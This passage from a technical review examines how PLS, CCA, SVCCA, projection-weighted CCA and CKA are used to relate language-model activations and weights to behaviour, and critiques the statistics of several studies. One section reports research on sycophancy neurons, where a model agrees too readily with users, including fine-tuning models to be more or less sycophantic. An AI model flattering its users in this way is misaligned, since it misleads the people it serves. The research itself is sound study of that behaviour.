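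X held the hidden states at the last token of each name in the question, and Y held the person's year of birth or death, or the place's latitude. A PLS regression with five components reached an R² above 0.8 for all three properties in Llama 3 8B, and for birth year in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The paper does not make clear whether these values come from held-out rows. Y is also a fact about the world, so the study examines the behaviour of interest, the yes-or-no answer, only through the intervention.

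For that test, the team added the first PLS direction to the hidden state at the second name and counted how often the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, this changed more answers about birth and death years than adding a random direction did. The effect appeared only in roughly the first half of the layers, perhaps because the model has passed the information on to later tokens by the second half.

For latitude, the PLS direction did little better than the random one. The model's low accuracy may explain this. With the best prompt, Llama 3 8B answered 56% of latitude comparisons correctly, where chance is 50%. Suppose it reliably answers some comparisons correctly and picks at random on the rest. The reliable answers would then cover only 12% of the comparisons, and nearly four-fifths of the correct answers would be correct by chance. The team kept only the comparisons that the model got right,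 but this filter can't remove answers that were correct by chance. For birth years, where accuracy was 75.6%, about a third of the correct answers would be correct by chance.

The measure of success is also weaker than the one Heinzerling and Inui used, because it counts any change of answer. If the question is whether Ronaldo was born before Messi, moving Messi's apparent year of birth later should change "no" to "yes", never the reverse. An edit that merely disrupted the model would produce both kinds of change and still score well. Counting only the predicted changes would deal with this, as would comparing the results with edits along the PLS direction for an unrelated property.

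El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that models answer in two steps, first retrieving the two numbers and then comparing them. Their results for birth and death years fit this account. They show more directly that changing a direction linked to the second person's year of birth can change the answer, but they don't show how the model makes the comparison. They also acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the size of the edit, which they did not vary systematically.

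### When PCA finds the same direction

PCA found the relevant direction as easily as PLS in a study of how models track which things belong together. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave models short texts describing seven objects in labelled boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. The model then had to complete a sentence saying what one box contained.

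The rows came from 1,000 such texts. X held the activations at the name of the box in the final sentence, and the outcome was the box's place in the list. On a development set, the first principal component and the first PLS component both predicted this place almost perfectly, so their scores must be nearly the same. For example, if two scores each correlate with a third variable at 0.99, they correlate with each other at 0.96 or more. The two components' weights could still differ if the units are redundant.

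The agreement depends on the texts. They all follow one template and differ only in the names, the objects and the order, so order was probably the largest source of variation in the activations. In a mixture of ordinary prompts, topic, length and style would also vary, and order might appear only in a late principal component. Researchers could still use PLS to look for it by supplying the order as Y. For birth years, where the names differed in many other ways, PCA needed far more components than PLS.

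Here too, PLS weights that resemble the first principal component would not be a concern, because there is evidence for the direction beyond its stability. Dai and colleagues moved the activations along the PCA direction in equal steps, and Llama 2 7B's answer moved down the list of objects. In one example, the correct answer was coffee. One step changed the answer to the stone, and two steps changed it to the map. Three steps gave the map again instead of the coat, but the next three steps gave the expected objects.

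The team also tested whether the direction represents order or just distance from the start of the text. They added filler phrases of different lengths before the list, which moved every box later in the text without changing the order. The values along the direction still followed the order and barely correlated with the length of the filler. The main edits used the PCA direction, so they support the PLS direction only indirectly.

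### Checkpoints as rows

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied PLS to changes in weights rather than to activations. The team followed models during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Each row was a saved checkpoint from one training run, and Y was the checkpoint's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. For each weight matrix, the team subtracted the original weights from the current ones, took the SVD of the difference, and used the first left singular vector as the checkpoint's row in X.

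The researchers fitted a one-component PLS regression for each weight matrix. The average R² was 0.914, and some matrices had values close to 1. The researchers take this as evidence that the main direction of change develops almost linearly with accuracy, which would make the rest of the training run predictable.

This R² is very weak evidence of predictive power, because the team calculated it on the same checkpoints they used to fit the regression. With few checkpoints and thousands of entries per vector, PLS can fit almost anything. If each vector had 4,096 entries that varied at random, with no relation to accuracy, one PLS component would still give an R² of about 0.995 with 20 checkpoints and about 0.95 with 200. Real checkpoints change gradually rather than at random, but shared trends over time can also produce strong correlations.

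Some findings do suggest that the R² is informative. It was lower for attention matrices than for MLP matrices, and the team reports that supervised fine-tuning and distillation, two other training methods, did not show the same regularity. When the team sorted the matrices by R² and applied the updates for only a third of them at a time, accuracy was highest for the third with the highest R². But many of these were MLP matrices in the middle and upper layers, which may matter more for other reasons. Some of the low R² values could also be artefacts, because SVD can return a vector with all its signs reversed, and the procedure in the paper has no step to align the signs between checkpoints.

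Extrapolation is a much better test because it goes beyond the checkpoints used in the fit. Cai and colleagues fitted PLS to the first 40% of a training run, calculated which vector would correspond to the final accuracy, and added the resulting update to the original model. The next table shows average scores on six reasoning benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms. These averages come directly from the six published scores and differ from the paper's own averages by up to half a point.

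| Algorithm | After 40% of training | With extrapolation | Fully trained | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.2 | 53.3 | 53.4 | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 59% |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 44% |

The paper reports that, with extrapolation, the GRPO and RLOO models reached 96% of the fully trained models' performance, compared with 88% and 91% without it. The share of the remaining gap that extrapolation closed is more informative than these scores, and it varies a great deal between algorithms. The method also worked for a smaller model that learned a simple form of poker by playing against itself. After 40% of training, extrapolation raised its win rate from 43% to 59%, compared with 65% at the end of training.

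These gains are evidence that early checkpoints contain information about later ones, but it is less clear that PLS is needed to extract it. The obvious comparison is with continuing the change in the weights in a straight line, or enlarging the current update. The procedure also seems to use information that would not be available before training finishes, because it expresses each checkpoint's accuracy as a fraction of the fully trained model's accuracy.

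### CCA on text embeddings

The closest example of CCA on a language model's representations is Wu and colleagues' sparse CCA of newsgroup posts. They analysed 3,000 posts, with 750 columns of embeddings in X and 1,000 columns in Y, one per word. A word's value was higher if the word was frequent in that post and rare in the others. They extracted ten components.

This design has about 1.7 samples per feature. Ordinary CCA would be useless, because two unrelated blocks of this size would give a first canonical correlation of about 0.91. The team therefore relied on sparsity and measured how closely the paired scores matched on posts left out of the fit. Their method performed about as well on this measure as an older, much slower form of sparse CCA, and the two methods found similar components, apart from reversed signs. This agreement shows that the components don't depend on one particular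 algorithm, but not that a new sample would give the same weights, because both methods used the same posts.

One component separated political posts about guns and general policy from those about the Middle East. The components matched the posts' topic labels well, which is an independent check because the analysis had not used those labels.

But an embedding is calculated from the text, so some link between the two blocks must exist, and the only question is which words it involves. The model is also a sentence encoder, which produces embeddings for comparing texts. It doesn't generate answers, so there are no hallucinations or refusals to study. The study therefore provides no evidence that CCA can find what drives a model's behaviour.

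Neither this study nor any of the PLS studies compares the stability of CCA and PLS weights on the same activations. A researcher could start with the hallucination data, repeatedly splitting the 1,006 articles into random halves, fitting PLS and ridge CCA to each half, and comparing the weights and the predictions for held-out articles. Using several scores per summary, such as invention, coverage and length, would also test whether the two methods group the behaviours in the same way.

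## Comparing one set of activations with another

CCA can also compare two blocks of activations. In the running example, X might hold the activations for the 1,000 prompts at layer 10, and Y the activations for the same prompts at layer 20, at a later checkpoint, or in another model. Researchers usually want one number for how similar the blocks are, rather than weights for individual units. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), the two standard choices are the mean of the canonical correlations and the mean of their squares.

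Arbitrary weights matter less here, because the canonical correlations stay the same however CCA divides the weight between identical units. Near-duplicates are still a problem, because the mean correlation counts every direction equally. Suppose each block has two units with a correlation of 0.98. If the sum of the units matches perfectly across the blocks but the difference between them is unrelated, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, even though the sum accounts for 99% of the variance in each block.

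Having too few rows does even more harm than before, because both blocks have thousands of columns. With 1,000 prompts and 999 independent columns in each block, every canonical correlation equals 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves more generally that a measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations cannot distinguish between blocks that have as many independent columns as rows. Adding rows helps only gradually. For two unrelated blocks of 4,096 units, the mean squared canonical correlation would be about 0.41 with 10,000 prompts and 0.04 with 100,000.

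### SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced CCA as a way to compare layers of neural networks. Their method first applies SVD to each block and keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on what remains and averages the correlations:

SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m,

where m is the number of directions in the smaller truncated block. The paper's appendix applies the 99% threshold to the singular values instead of their squares, which keeps more directions.

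Three imaginary blocks of activations illustrate the need for truncation. Block A has 50 dimensions. Blocks B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A perfectly. The other 150 are noise in B but useful signals in C. CCA gives the same correlations for A and B as for A and C, although A captures everything useful in B and only part of what is useful in C. Truncation, such as applying PCA before CCA, can separate the two cases if the noise in B has little variance, but it fails if a useful signal also has little variance.

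The main experiments used networks that sort small images into ten classes. SVCCA found the directions shared by two copies of a network trained from different random starting points. Keeping only the top 25 of these directions in a layer of 512 neurons gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping the whole layer. Matching that accuracy took far more neurons when they were chosen at random or for having the highest activations. A language model probably needs many more directions, because predicting the next token is much harder than choosing between ten classes.

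Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer during training with its final state. Layers near the input generally settled first, so the team tried freezing them early. This saved computation and slightly improved accuracy on new images.

### Projection-weighted CCA

SVCCA still gives equal weight to every direction it keeps. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the plain mean with a weighted one. Let hᵢ be the ith CCA score for X, rescaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the column for unit j. The weight and the resulting similarity are

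αᵢ = |hᵢ′x₁| + |hᵢ′x₂| + …

PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …).

A score gets a larger weight if it has large covariances with many units. The weights come from only one block, so swapping X and Y can change the result.

The idea came from watching networks train. Many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state kept changing after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable, while the 100 least settled kept drifting. Morcos and colleagues interpreted the drifting directions as unnecessary noise.

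By the new measure, wider image networks ended up more similar to one another than narrow ones. The distance between networks had a correlation of −0.96 with accuracy on new images. This does not show that similarity improves accuracy, because the networks differed in width, which could affect both. The team also studied LSTMs, an older kind of language model that reads text one token at a time. Here too, the layers nearest the input settled first, and the weighted mean showed this more clearly than the plain mean.

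### From PLS to CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proposed a measure with a different origin, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its numerator comes from the matrix that PLS correlation decomposes. When the columns are centred, X′Y is the matrix of covariances between the blocks, multiplied by n − 1. Call its singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, and let ‖M‖² stand for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. This always equals the sum of the matrix's squared singular values, so

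‖X′Y‖² = s₁² + s₂² + …

Apart from a constant, this is the sum of the squared covariances of all the PLS components. CKA rescales it so that a block has a similarity of 1 with itself:

CKA = ‖X′Y‖² / (‖X′X‖ ‖Y′Y‖).

CCA does the same with whitened blocks. The squared canonical correlations are the squared singular values of the whitened cross-block matrix Ω, and their mean is their sum divided by the number of columns in the smaller block.

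Writing both measures in terms of principal components shows how they differ. Let λᵢ be the variance of component i of X, μⱼ the variance of component j of Y, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between their scores. If p is the number of columns in the smaller block, then

mean squared canonical correlation = Σ rᵢⱼ² / p

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼrᵢⱼ² / √(Σλᵢ² Σμⱼ²),

where each sum covers all the components or pairs of components. CCA gives every pair equal weight. CKA multiplies each squared correlation by both variances, so a few large components can determine the result.

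For example, suppose each block has 100 components, one with a variance of 100 and the other 99 with a variance of 1 each. The large component has about half of the total variance. The next table compares the case where the blocks share only the large component with the case where they share only the small ones. It also includes the fraction of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains.

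| Measure | Weight on a component | Only the large one shared | Only the 99 small ones shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared canonical correlation | equal | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Projection-weighted CCA (approximate) | standard deviation | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Regression of X on Y | variance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | product of the two variances | 0.99 | 0.01 |

These values are all correct, because each measure quantifies something different. But "the two models are 99% similar" would be a poor summary of either case.

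CKA's weighting could matter a lot in language models. Quemy found that nearly all the variance in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B lay along one direction. If the variance in each of two blocks is concentrated this way, CKA is roughly the squared correlation between their first components. If those components both reflect prompt length, CKA will be close to 1 however much the rest of the activations differ.

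### How reliable the numbers are

One way to test a similarity measure is to check whether it matches corresponding layers of two networks with the same design. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting points, then matched each layer of one copy to the most similar layer of another. A match was correct if both layers were at the same depth. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, regression 45.4%, SVCCA 10% to 15%, and projection-weighted CCA 11.1%. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

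Many researchers preferred CKA after this result, but the result is weak evidence about language models. In the paper's test on Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, every measure did better than chance, and the mean squared canonical correlation was among the best, slightly ahead of linear CKA.

CKA can also be high by chance, although it remains usable with more units than rows. If a researcher shuffles the rows of Y in every possible way, the average CKA is

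√(PRx × PRy) / (n − 1),

where PRx and PRy are the participation ratios of the two blocks in the sample. With 1,000 prompts, this is about 0.02 if both ratios are 19. For unrelated blocks of uncorrelated units with equal variances, it is about 0.09 with 100 units per block and 0.80 with 4,096. A wider model can therefore appear more similar to others simply because it has more units.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines the idea that different AI models are converging on similar representations. It finds that width and depth both bias raw similarity scores. To correct for this, it computes scores on shuffled rows, as in a permutation test, and rescales the raw scores so that those at or below a high percentile of the shuffled scores become 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

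Models with more layers can look more similar because researchers often report the score of the most similar pair of layers. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs, so the highest score will be partly due to luck. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for this by applying the same shuffle to every layer of a model and then choosing the best pair again. This way, the real and shuffled scores are both selected from the same number of pairs.

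These corrections account for chance but not for trivial similarities, such as both blocks varying with prompt length. Shuffling the rows destroys that shared link too, so a CKA score that depends only on length would still be far higher than the shuffled scores. Researchers can check for this by removing the effect of length from both blocks, or by leaving out the largest component, and then measuring the similarity again.

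### Sycophancy neurons in 23 models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, used CCA to compare neurons associated with particular behaviours. They studied repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, where it agrees too readily with the user. The 23 models came from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. The cross-model comparison covered sycophancy and went as follows:

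1. Give every model the same 6,678 responses from an existing dataset, some sycophantic and some not.
2. Average each MLP neuron's activation over the words that express the response's stance.
3. Train a probe with an L1 penalty to recognise the sycophantic responses, and keep the neurons with positive weights. This left 42 to 101 neurons per model.
4. Run PCA on these neurons and keep enough components for 90% of the variance.
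5. Run CCA on each pair of models, with as many canonical components as the smaller retained block allows.

The team repeated the analysis using each neuron's contribution to the MLP's output instead of its activation. The main text defines this contribution as a signed value, but the experiments used its absolute value. As a control, the team ran the same PCA and CCA on an equal number of random neurons. The component counts in the next table are averages over all pairs, calculated from the published counts for each model.

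| Result | Activations | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical components per pair | about 6 | about 21 |
| Mean canonical correlation, selected neurons | 0.515 | 0.648 |
| Mean canonical correlation, random neurons | 0.222 | 0.233 |
| First canonical correlation, selected neurons | 0.938 | 0.974 |
| First canonical correlation, random neurons (appendix) | 0.667 | 0.817 |
| First canonical correlation, random neurons (main text) | 0.367 | 0.317 |

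The paper gives two conflicting sets of values for the first canonical correlation with random neurons. Its appendix discusses the higher set and includes a warning that CCA can find a strong first correlation between unrelated data. That is unlikely to explain the correlation here, because two unrelated blocks with 101 components each and 6,678 independent rows would give a first correlation of only about 0.24. Every model read the same text, so the random neurons probably share real information, such as the topic or length of the response.

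The high first correlation for the selected neurons is also unsurprising, because the neurons in every model were selected, using probes, to predict the same labels. If a score from each of two models correlates with those labels at 0.95, the two scores must correlate with each other at 0.80 or higher.

The mean correlation is better evidence that the selected neurons have more in common, but the control matches only the number of neurons. Random neurons are probably less correlated with one another, so they would need more components to reach 90% of the variance, and averaging over more components usually lowers the mean. For contributions, the selected neurons' mean of 0.648 over 21 components adds up to 13.6. If the random neurons needed 40 components, their mean of 0.233 would add up to 9.3, which is proportionally much closer than the two means are. A fairer control would use the same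 number of components for both sets.

Models from the same family had more similar activations (mean correlation 0.627) than models from different families (0.480). The gap was smaller for contributions (0.677 and 0.639). The most similar pairs were base models and their instruction-tuned versions (0.754 and 0.798).

These numbers don't measure how sycophantic the models are, because the labels describe responses the models read, not responses they wrote. Two models could recognise flattery in the same way even if only one flatters its users.

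The team tested the effect on behaviour more directly with steering experiments, which changed the activations of the repetition neurons along the components the team had kept. Going from the strongest reduction to the strongest increase raised the repetition rate in all 23 models, by 12 percentage points on average. This is evidence that the activations affect repetition, but it comes from the intervention, not the similarity scores.

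### Similar activations and similar behaviour

Suppose two blocks have the same number of independent dimensions and enough rows to rule out overfitting. If all their canonical correlations equal 1, each block contains everything a linear probe could find in the other. A linear probe that predicts refusal from one model's activations would then have an exact counterpart in the other model. The two models may still refuse different prompts, because their later layers can use the same information differently.

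When a similarity score is below 1, whatever the two blocks don't share could be what predicts behaviour. In the example with 100 components, CKA is 0.99 when the blocks share only the large component, so all the information about refusal could be in the 99 components that differ. The mean canonical correlation is 0.99 when the blocks share all but one component, and that component could be what predicts refusal.

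A change in similarity during training can also be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to be more or less sycophantic, using supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They measured how much the subspace retained by PCA overlapped with the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was about 0.94 after DPO and 0.77 to 0.80 after supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the geometry behind a behaviour, while DPO mainly changes how the model uses that geometry.

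But DPO also changed the behaviour much less. After training for and against sycophancy, the probabilities of the sycophantic answers were 0.37 and 0.34 with DPO, compared with 0.89 and 0.44 with fine-tuning. The higher overlap after DPO may simply mean that less had changed. Comparing checkpoints with equal changes in behaviour would distinguish between the two explanations.

Networks can also behave alike when their activations differ. Morcos and colleagues trained some image networks on correct labels and others on random labels, which the networks could only memorise. The memorising networks gave nearly identical outputs on the training images, but their later hidden layers were much less similar to one another than those of the networks trained on correct labels. On new images, the memorising networks' outputs differed too. Similarity therefore depends on the inputs, and two language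 models that look alike on everyday questions may differ on jailbreak attempts.

How well activations match behaviour also depends on how researchers measure behaviour. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on two tasks with the same 5,000 nouns. In one task, the model saw a noun and chose the two most related words from a list of 16. In the other, it named any five associated words. The team calculated how similar each pair of nouns was in the model's answers and in its activations, then correlated the two sets. The forced choices matched the activations substantially better than the free associations did. The team attributes much of the gap to the data, because free answers rarely overlap between nouns.

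In a further test on words left out of the fit, similarities in behaviour improved predictions of similarities in the activations beyond what standard word embeddings and the average of the other models provided. This test links a model's behaviour to its own activations, which a comparison of two activation blocks cannot do. To find out whether two models share a mechanism for refusal, a researcher could learn a linear map between their activations on ordinary prompts and use it to transfer a refusal direction from one model to the other. The researcher could then test whether steering along that direction changes the second model's refusals.
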